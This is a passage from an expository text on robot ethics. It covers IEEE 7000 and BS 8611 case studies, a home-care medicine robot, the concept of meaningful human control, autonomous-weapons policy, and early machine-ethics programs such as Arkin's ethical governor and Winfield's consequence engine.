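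| Threats | The software misses a quiet "not now"; the planner treats the refusal as a failed delivery and tries again; nobody reads the alert |
| System requirement | The robot closes its drawer within 5 seconds of a refusal and does not offer the dose again unless the resident asks or a nurse orders it; if the prescriber has marked the medicine as urgent, the robot alerts the duty nurse within 1 minute |
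| Organisational requirement | A nurse is on duty at every delivery time and phones the resident within 15 minutes of an alert |

A tester can now check the robot without settling any philosophical question. Twenty volunteers of the residents' age, some with soft or slurred speech, each refuse five dummy tablets in their own words, all carrying the urgent mark. The robot passes if it follows the drawer and repeat-offer rules for at least 98 of the 100 refusals and the nurse receives an alert within a minute of each refusal the robot recognises.

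The pass mark of 98 is an ethical choice. The fleet delivers 800 doses a day. If residents refuse one dose in twenty, they refuse 40 a day, and a robot that only just passes would ignore 0.8 of those refusals a day, or between five and six a week. The company's management should decide whether that is acceptable, because otherwise an engineer will decide it by choosing a round number. The average can also hide unfairness. If both failures come from the volunteer with the quietest voice, the robot ignores two of that person's five refusals, so the tester should also report results for each volunteer.

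Ranking the values helps less here than one might expect. A refused dose creates a conflict between autonomy and health whatever their order on a list, although Spiekermann and Winkler write that IEEE 7000 does not treat core values as trade-offs. The weight of a value also changes with the situation, as Vallor argued in the comparison of machine ethics with value alignment. The requirement in the table handles the conflict by using autonomy to determine what the robot does next and health to determine whom it alerts.

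### What the case studies found

Winfield and Winkle tried ethical risk assessment on a fictional product, an internet-connected teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner's face and lets parents watch and speak through it. The exercise led them to suggest that the bear should sometimes "need to sleep", to limit obsessive play, and that its software should avoid language suggesting it has feelings. They also found hazards missing from the 2016 edition of BS 8611, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents.

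Their tables rate only how likely each hazard is. Yet they drop the bear's child-minder function because "the risk and its consequences are so great", which is partly a judgment of severity. A separate severity column would have shown that reason. They acknowledge that the process is subjective and that there is no agreed measure for psychological hazards such as trusting a robot too much.

*EHAZOP* (2024) describes a workshop method for finding the ethical hazards of assistive robots. Its first trial, held around a humanoid robot in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, had three participants on site and two online, all of them authors of the paper. Such a trial can show that the method is workable for people who already understand it, but not how a group of residents and carers would respond to it.

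There is more evidence for IEEE 7000, though much of it comes from people who helped write the standard. Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group, and Till Winkler, who was a member, report that stakeholders in three case studies each identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, innovation management students found 54 ways in which the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. According to WU Vienna, which ran the case, the students imagined the views of patients, doctors and others. Their list is therefore evidence of how many ideas the questions prompt, but it may lack things only a real patient would know.

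In another exercise, students studied a system that tracks the location of older customers in a fashion shop. A group that had read a standard list of values named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Students who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers named helpfulness as the most important value, because customers cared less about privacy if they got quick service in return. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that value lists can bias a team. But the groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A safer conclusion is that a team should talk to the people who will use the system.

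Bednar and Spiekermann made a more systematic comparison between the three ethical questions and product roadmapping, the usual way of planning a product's features over time. Participants used both methods to plan a smart teddy bear, a bike courier app and a telemedicine system. With the ethical questions, they had more than three times as many ideas about values, and those ideas were more original and covered harm to a wider range of people. Citing an earlier working paper, Spiekermann and Winkler make the stronger claim that the ethical method detects ten times as much harm as ordinary development. Roadmapping is a weak comparison for either claim, because it concentrates on markets and technical features. A comparison with BS 8611, or with a competent hazard workshop, would be more informative.

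After UNICEF's Yoma platform tried the method, its chief technology officer estimated, in an interview with Spiekermann, an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use it again. All these results concern ideas and designs, and none measures whether users later suffered less harm. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists measuring how ethical a system is among the method's open challenges.

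### Late consultation and publicity

People often complain that consultation starts after the important decisions have been made, and the telemedicine case supports this. Spiekermann and Winkler report that once a product's business purpose is fixed, managers are less willing to change it in response to ethical findings. If the home-care company has already promised investors that robots will halve the number of visits, residents can influence details such as the robot's colour, but they can't prevent the loss of their carers.

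Another complaint is that companies consult people for publicity. IEEE 7000 offers some protection because its value register lets an auditor trace a requirement back to the concern behind it. But top management still has the main say in how much each value matters, so a company can listen carefully to residents and then rank their concerns last. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard does not prescribe what is ethical and that following it cannot guarantee an ethical system. A company therefore exaggerates if it advertises its use of IEEE 7000 as proof that its robot is ethical.

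A reviewer can use the project's files to judge whether a consultation was genuine. The first meeting with residents should predate the order for the robots. Some participants should be people whom neither the company nor its supplier chose or paid to promote the product. The register should list requests that were rejected, with reasons, and at least one change that cost the company money. If the design did not change after the consultation, the participants may have had no objections, but more likely they had no chance to change anything.

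Even with these checks, residents consulted early are judging a machine they have never seen. They may welcome a robot in a drawing and dislike it in the hallway, or the reverse. The remedy is to ask them again during a small trial, while the company can still send the robots back.

### When not to build

Both procedures can end in a decision to drop a function or a whole product. Winfield and Winkle removed the teddy bear's child-minder function because they expected parents to rely on it too much. One of IEEE 7000's ranking criteria is that stakeholders agree the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. A company that took this criterion seriously would drop the product if stakeholders did not agree.

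Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe SPICE, a British climate research project that planned to pump water through a long hose held up by a balloon. The trial would have tested equipment that might one day spread sunlight-reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere. The funders made it conditional on a review by an independent panel. The water would have done no harm, but the panel considered what the test was for and asked for more work on its social implications, so the funders postponed the trial. The researchers later cancelled it, partly because of a patent application connected with the technology.

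The medicine robot's hardest hazard to remedy is that carers would no longer see residents every day. If the daily visit is the only adequate remedy and the company can afford the robots only by cancelling visits, it should not introduce them. If it keeps the visits, the carer could fill a simple timed dispenser each morning, and many residents would not need a robot at all. The strongest remaining case for the robot is a resident who cannot reach a dispenser and needs medicine when no carer is available. Refusing to build it would also harm that resident, who would go on missing doses. The company might therefore build 20 robots for such residents instead of 200.

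## Choosing which decisions stay with people

If the company goes ahead with the medicine robot, its designers must then settle which decisions the robot makes and which it leaves to people. Nobody can approve every decision, because the robot replans its path many times a second. A stop button protects the resident very little if the person holding it does not understand what the robot is doing. The concept of meaningful human control is meant to specify what control requires beyond the ability to stop the robot.

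The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats soon adopted the term, but they had no definition that an engineer could design for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

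### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Under this theory, people are responsible only if the process behind the action can respond to strong reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to the reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Someone who knowingly decides by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply similar conditions to the people and the machine together.

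Tracking means that the machine responds to the relevant human moral reasons, so that if those reasons were different, its behaviour would be different too. The machine also has to track the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

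A medicine robot could make the same kind of mistake if it recorded a dose as taken whenever the compartment in its drawer was empty. The record would usually be correct. But the nurse cares about whether the resident swallowed the tablet, and the robot would record the dose as taken even if the resident dropped the tablet into a plant pot.

The reasons a machine tracks have to be human, but they need not be its operator's. A self-driving car should follow a public authority's traffic rules, even if the person inside interprets them differently. So someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can judge whether a machine tracks the right ones. When a resident refuses a dose, the resident's reasons should come before the company's interest in completing deliveries.

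Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the machine be in a position to understand what it can do and what its use may cause. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the effects.

This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of a crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who defers to an automatic collision-avoidance system has no time to examine it in an emergency, so the pilot has a duty to check it before the flight. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for most of that check, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

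### Why a button is not enough

In a badly designed version of the medicine service, a resident tells the robot that she has already taken her tablet. The software fails to interpret this and alerts a supervisor. His screen shows the outline of a person in bed, the words "Delivery interrupted" and a button marked "Resume", which he presses.

The supervisor would have approved the action whatever the resident had said, because her words never reached him. The robot's behaviour therefore does not track her reason, even though a person approved it. Tracing to the supervisor also fails if he thinks that "interrupted" always means a blocked path. The centre's rate of about 100 requests an hour gives him little time to find out, and even a well-informed supervisor has limited attention.

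Tracing might still lead to somebody else, but it can also fail for everyone in the chain. An engineer may know that the software mistakes some refusals for interruptions, but assume that the care company's nurses deal with them. The care manager may accept responsibility for every delivery, but believe that the software recognises every refusal. Neither of them both understands the flaw and accepts responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among weapons programmers and military commanders. The remedy is to teach the care manager what the engineer knows before she approves the robot.

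A machine can meet both conditions without anyone watching it. One evening a resident says "not tonight", and the robot responds to the resident's reason by closing its drawer, although no supervisor is connected. The care manager who approved the rule has seen the trials, knows that the robot misses about two refusals in a hundred, and has agreed in writing to take responsibility for them. People can control a machine from a distance and in advance, as long as their decisions still determine what it does.

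Designers can also achieve control by changing a machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control on a road with separate cycle lanes. Similarly, if a pharmacist seals each dose in its own packet, the robot does not need to decide how many tablets to hand over.

### Four properties and the questions they raise

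Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for a design review. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) used them to derive four properties that are more practical. The thirteen researchers, who included van den Hoven, developed the properties by brainstorming across several disciplines. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and a system that scores job interviews, but did not test whether machines with these properties cause less harm.

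Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the first property a moral operational design domain. An ordinary operating domain describes where a machine can work, and the moral one adds what it ought to do there. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but that use is not acceptable. Engineers can enforce physical limits with geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a mapped area, or with software that blocks unsafe commands, such as the software on some aircraft. Moral limits are less clear because people disagree about them and nobody can express them fully in numbers. The researchers therefore want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from those limits.

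The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible models of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver who thinks the car is steering is in danger if the car's software treats the driver as in control, even if both are working normally.

The third property is that people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A reviewer might check this by calculating how far the robot travels before the supervisor can stop it. In an invented example, his video arrives one second late, he needs three seconds to notice a problem and press stop, and the command takes half a second to reach the robot. At half a metre a second, the robot travels 2.25 metres in that time. The supervisor has the authority to stop it but cannot prevent a collision with someone one metre away, so he should not be responsible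 for such collisions.

The fourth property links the machine's actions to human decisions in both directions. Whoever makes a morally important decision about the machine should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to follow an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than tracing originally did, since someone could understand the machine perfectly and leave no record.

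| Property | Questions for the team | An answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | What may the robot never be used for? Who decided that, and what prevents it? | "The manual tells customers not to do it." |
| Compatible pictures | What does the supervisor think the robot does after a refusal? What does it actually do? | The supervisor and the engineer give different answers. |
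| Ability, authority and responsibility | Can each responsible person see the problem, act in time and overrule the robot? | "The supervisor is responsible because he can always press stop." |
| Links to human decisions | Who approved this behaviour, and what did they know? Can you show the record for one particular delivery? | "The software decided." |

The reviewer should ask the engineers, supervisors and managers the questions separately, because a team can easily agree on the right answers in a meeting. The second property fails when people hold different beliefs without noticing, and a group answer could hide those differences.

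### Sorting the medicine robot's decisions

Liu and Xu propose to sort decisions by risk. An AI system may make low-risk decisions by itself and propose moderate-risk ones under human supervision, but it may only assist a person in making high-risk ones. This works poorly for moving machines. Braking for a toddler is a high-risk decision that a robot has to make alone, because no supervisor can react quickly enough. The robot should not decide whether to tell a daughter that her mother refused a vitamin tablet, even though telling her carries little physical risk.

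The designers should also ask whether there is time to consult someone, whether the right answer depends on reasons the sensors cannot detect, and who is entitled to decide. The medicine robot, for example, might refer some questions to a remote centre and follow the replies, but no reply could authorise it to do anything marked "never".

| Decision | Allocation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which path to follow and when to brake | Robot takes it | A person would react too late |
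| Closing the drawer after a refusal | Robot takes it | The resident has already decided |
| Whether to set out with a low battery | Robot takes it under a fixed rule: it leaves only with enough charge to deliver and return | The company can settle this in advance |
| Opening a half-closed bathroom door | Robot refers it to the resident, then to the supervisor | The resident may be undressed, or may have fallen |
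| Offering a dose the resident says she has already taken | Robot refers it to the nurse | She may be right, and a second dose could harm her |
| Telling the family about a refusal | Robot refers it to the nurse | The resident may have asked the company not to |
| Changing a dose | Never | Only a prescriber may do so |
| Overriding a refusal because the resident seems confused | Never | A clinician has to assess the resident |
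| Hiding medicine in food, or blocking the resident's way | Never | This would be deception or restraint |

Referring a decision takes someone's time. Suppose a quarter of the fleet's 40 refusals a day concern urgent medicines, and a nurse spends ten minutes on each call. The urgent calls take 100 minutes a day. Referring every refusal would take 400 minutes, most of a nurse's shift. If the company does not pay for that time, the nurse will hurry the calls and end up like the supervisor with the "Resume" button.

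Every referral also needs a rule for what happens until somebody answers. If the robot waits twenty minutes at the bathroom door and then returns to its charger, the designers have in effect decided that the dose can wait. That may be fine for a vitamin tablet, but some medicines for Parkinson's disease depend on precise timing, so the robot should call a carer much sooner for those. The waiting rule should be part of how decisions are divided between people and the robot, because on a busy night it may determine the outcome of more cases than people do.

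### Is the idea too vague, too hard to measure or too permissive?

The most common complaint is that the concept is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition, is not part of international humanitarian law, and is hard to use in legislation because its scope is uncertain. Their own chapter illustrates the problem. It credits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with the concept and describes its main principle as humans having the final say over lethal choices, but the 2018 account is less strict and allows in principle for a weapon that attacks without a live operator.

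Part of the vagueness is deliberate, as tracking does not specify whose reasons count because the answer differs between a road, a hospital and a battlefield. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to remove one ambiguity in the theory so that designers could apply it more easily. The phrase "meaningful human control" is probably too vague for a law. It is more useful in a review of a particular machine, where the team has to name the people, their reasons and the decisions.

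Measuring control is harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a threshold for how reliably a machine should respond, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that checking the moral domain is not a yes-or-no test. But testers can measure parts of it. They could build 50 pairs of scenes that differ only in a relevant fact, such as whether the resident says yes or no, and 50 pairs that differ only in an irrelevant one, such as the curtains. A robot that changes its behaviour in 47 of the first 50 pairs and 2 of the second 50 tracks the relevant facts fairly well. If the figures are 47 and 30, it is often reacting to irrelevant details. A reviewer can test tracing by asking the responsible manager to predict what the robot will do in ten scenes and then running them. These tests cannot establish that the team chose the right reasons for the robot to respond to.

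The charge of permissiveness rests on a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise themselves. A commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants and she understands it fully, so it meets both conditions for meaningful human control. They accept this result because they consider such control necessary but not sufficient for a machine to be morally acceptable.

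*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the theory to software agents, reports a stricter reading. On this reading, a system must track normative reasons, meaning those that really count for or against an action, and not just whatever moves the person in charge. The paper also distinguishes proximal from distal tracking. A medicine robot that obeys every instruction from the remote centre but works against the resident's health and wishes would succeed at proximal tracking and fail at distal tracking.

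The stricter reading closes the loophole, but it strengthens the other two objections, since people disagree about which reasons count. It would also imply that the commander lacked meaningful control over an attack she planned and carried out. It seems clearer for a reviewer to ask first whether anyone was in control, and then whether what they wanted was right.

### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator chooses each target. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). This makes weapons the hardest case for human control. Designers also cannot simplify a battlefield as they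 can a hallway, the enemy tries to mislead the sensors, and nobody can reverse a killing.

One argument against autonomous weapons appeals to human dignity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a view, put forward by the Holy See, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. The victim dies without anyone having considered whether to spare that particular person. Better technology cannot answer this argument, because it does not depend on how often the weapon makes mistakes. Critics can reply that an artillery crew often does not know whom its shells will kill either. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that use sensors to pick out individual people, and weak against a system that shoots down missiles.

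The legal argument for leaving attack decisions to people depends on whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. These laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that robots could not track the reasoning this involves. A weapon would have to tell civilians from fighters, and also recognise civilians who seem to have joined the armed resistance. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, warns that the effects of such weapons are difficult to predict and limit.

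Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines might be more precise than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait until it is surer of its target. If true, this would be a strong reason to use such weapons, since sparing civilians matters more than whether a person or a machine does it. But a precise weapon can still hit the wrong house, and avoiding that requires judgment about the target. The claim is also hard to check because, as Anews notes, public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

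The third argument concerns accountability. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof and others have studied how militaries spread targeting decisions over many people and stages, and the lawyer Mark Roorda has argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedure can keep control without an operator at the moment of attack. The robotics ethicist Peter Asaro insists that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that present procedures are enough. Before using a weapon that attacks without an operator, a commander would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can obey the law in that place, how likely the enemy is to take it over, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. If she cannot judge these things, a rule that makes her responsible assigns blame without giving her control over the weapon.

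The main argument against keeping these decisions with people is military need. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and jamming can cut it. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. One strike by a small drone may occupy three to six people. Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy now because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", although they write earlier that nobody has fielded complete autonomy. The risk of jamming is a good reason to let a drone navigate by itself, but a weaker reason to let it choose whom to kill, since a drone that loses its link could also continue to a target that a person had approved, or turn back.

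### The US directive

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must oversee development and use, with some exceptions. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

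Many people, including officers, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which deals with the 2012 version, quotes a colonel who said so in 2021 and calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official made a similar claim, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the military has used its weapons, but it is misleading about the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without further intervention by an operator and does not ban them.

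On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. His letter (Gallego, 2026) asked how the new version would prevent American troops from being attacked by their own weapons, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text may want to check whether the Pentagon has replaced it.

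Military doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. The Pentagon's targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also quotes a Pentagon official who says the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

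Bondar and Mande add that the directive's definition should cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone that strikes them. This matters for human control even when an officer approves each strike, because an officer who sees only the software's recommended target may be in the same position as the supervisor with the "Resume" button.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the treaty's seventh review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*,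 2026).

The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that most countries supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

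Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

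Nakamitsu's optimism has some basis, because the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument and now have a mandate to develop it. But the conference created no new restrictions. Until states agree on some, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. The convention also works by consensus. Some states have used this rule for years to block progress, as campaigners complained shortly before the conference in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The states that opposed a binding treaty in November can therefore oppose one again when the experts report.

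## Writing ethical rules and trade-offs into the machine

Once the home-care company has chosen which decisions the medicine robot makes by itself, programmers have to turn them into code. Some are easy, such as checking the battery level and the distance to make sure the robot leaves only with enough charge to deliver and return. Others involve a conflict, such as between respecting a patient's refusal and preventing a heart attack, and the program needs a way to weigh one value against another. Researchers in machine ethics have built several programs that do this. Nearly all are laboratory prototypes, so they offer little evidence about safety in homes or on roads. Each also fails in a different way, which a team should understand before copying the design.

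### Kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. One of Moor's examples is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine checks the account and pays out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near.
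- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically important facts in varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* can also justify many of its judgments, and has consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adults are the main example.

Carrying tablets is enough to make the medicine robot an ethical impact agent. If its drawer closes after every refusal, it is also an implicit ethical agent. It would be an explicit one if it weighed the resident's wishes against the danger of a missed dose and chose between them. Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be one of degree. He recommends aiming for explicit agents, because full ones may never exist and he thinks implicit ones are too modest a goal. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker kinds are not agents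 at all. The objection doesn't change how anyone writes the code, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a machine called an "agent" is responsible for what it does.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted the programs by where their standards come from. In a top-down design, programmers start from an ethical theory or a set of rules and break it into steps that a computer can carry out. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simple example, JEREMY, which applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to +2, and how likely it is, which the program converts to a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

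Suppose the resident has refused a tablet and the robot could offer it again. A second offer would very probably annoy her a little (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and might please her daughter a great deal (+2 × 0.5 = +1.0). The total is +0.2, against 0 for leaving her alone, so JEREMY would recommend offering it again. Most ethicists reject this kind of utilitarianism because it allows benefits to others to override one person's rights.

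A bottom-up program starts without an ethical theory and learns acceptable behaviour from examples, rewards or simulated evolution, as systems do in much value alignment research. A hybrid program takes its basic values from a theory and learns from cases how to balance them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that robots might spare more civilians than soldiers do, led the design of an "ethical governor" for armed drones. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept their speed within bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works in six steps:

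1. The drone's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks these against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. If the attack violates nothing, the governor checks whether the mission's rules require it. If they don't, it blocks the attack too.
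5. For an attack that passes both checks, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should do the least collateral damage. If even that damage is too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.
6. When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason, so that the operator or the planning software can look for an alternative.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the program treats a cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. A table in the program sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of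 military importance, from none at level 1 to a high degree at level 5. The governor therefore combines seemingly absolute prohibitions with a trade-off between lives and military advantage. People have to choose the values in the table, and the researchers used hypothetical ones for the demonstration.

The design also assumes that the software can recognise the target correctly, which is the hardest part of the problem. If the software mistakes a wedding party in an open field for soldiers, no prohibition applies and the governor does not block the attack. It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted the governor. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department.

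*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) argues that elder care and other services also need ways to make robots follow moral standards. In an interview with Weng, Arkin said his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

A governor would suit the decisions that the home-care company has marked "never", such as changing a dose or blocking the resident's way. Its code can be short and separate from the planner, so engineers can verify it more easily than the whole robot, and it still works after a bad update to the planner. But whenever there is doubt, the governor makes the robot do nothing, which is usually the right default for a weapon. The medicine robot needs a matching instruction for each prohibition, as it does for its fallback state, such as calling the nurse whenever the governor blocks a delivery.

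### Winfield's consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that looks for ways to help someone, whereas a governor can only reject bad actions. The small wheeled robot uses a consequence engine, which is a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. Twice a second, the engine takes everyone's current position and heading and simulates about 30 possible next moves over the following ten seconds. It then scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

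To explain the scoring, Winfield and his co-authors imagine a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground:

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot's rule is to pick the move that puts the person in the least danger. If every move is equally safe for the person, it picks one that is safe for itself. Here it turns right and risks a low-speed collision, because any other move would let the person fall. An ordinary collision-avoidance system would have kept the robot still.

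The researchers tested the rule with real robots in an arena about two metres wide. The hole existed only in software, and a second robot that could not detect it stood in for the person. The ethical robot headed off this "person" in every run. The researchers then added a second "person" at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (Winfield, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper).

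The robot saved neither "person" in 42% of runs, even though it had time to save one. Videos showed that it would start towards one, detect that the other was also in danger, turn, and arrive too late for either. In the successful runs, only small random differences in starting positions and timing made it favour one over the other.

Winfield and his co-authors deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but whether the robot should stick to its choice is a separate question. Leaving the rule out led to cases where the robot saved nobody, which no ethical theory recommends when saving one is possible. A programmer could have prevented this by making the robot choose at random and commit to the result, without taking any position on whose life matters more.

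The experimental setting was also much simpler than a home. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulation, and the researchers gave the robot the hole's location. The engine predicted that the "person" would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and corrected this prediction every half second. A frail resident who stops, turns and reaches for a chair is harder to predict, and a robot that bumps into her to keep her away from a stair could itself make her fall.

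Winfield writes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that consequences are much easier to program than duties or virtues. That is true of open-ended duties like honesty, but prohibitions are also easy to program when lawyers have already written them down, as Arkin's governor shows. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots any moral principles, their own and one by Michael and Susan Anderson.

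### The Andersons' principle learned from cases

Computer scientist Michael Anderson, philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program is a hybrid that takes its duties from medical ethics and learns how to balance them from cases on which ethicists agree.

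The program scores each option on three duties. For avoiding harm, +2 means the option will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. The benefit score uses the same scale for the option's likely effect on the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. It scores +1 if the worker doubts this.

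Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases in which a patient refuses treatment. The ethicists would accept the refusal in two of them. One patient turns down a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and another turns down a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about it. In the other two, the ethicists would try again to persuade the patient. A man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. Another man, depressed by years of rejection, refuses simple surgery to remove a growth from his face.

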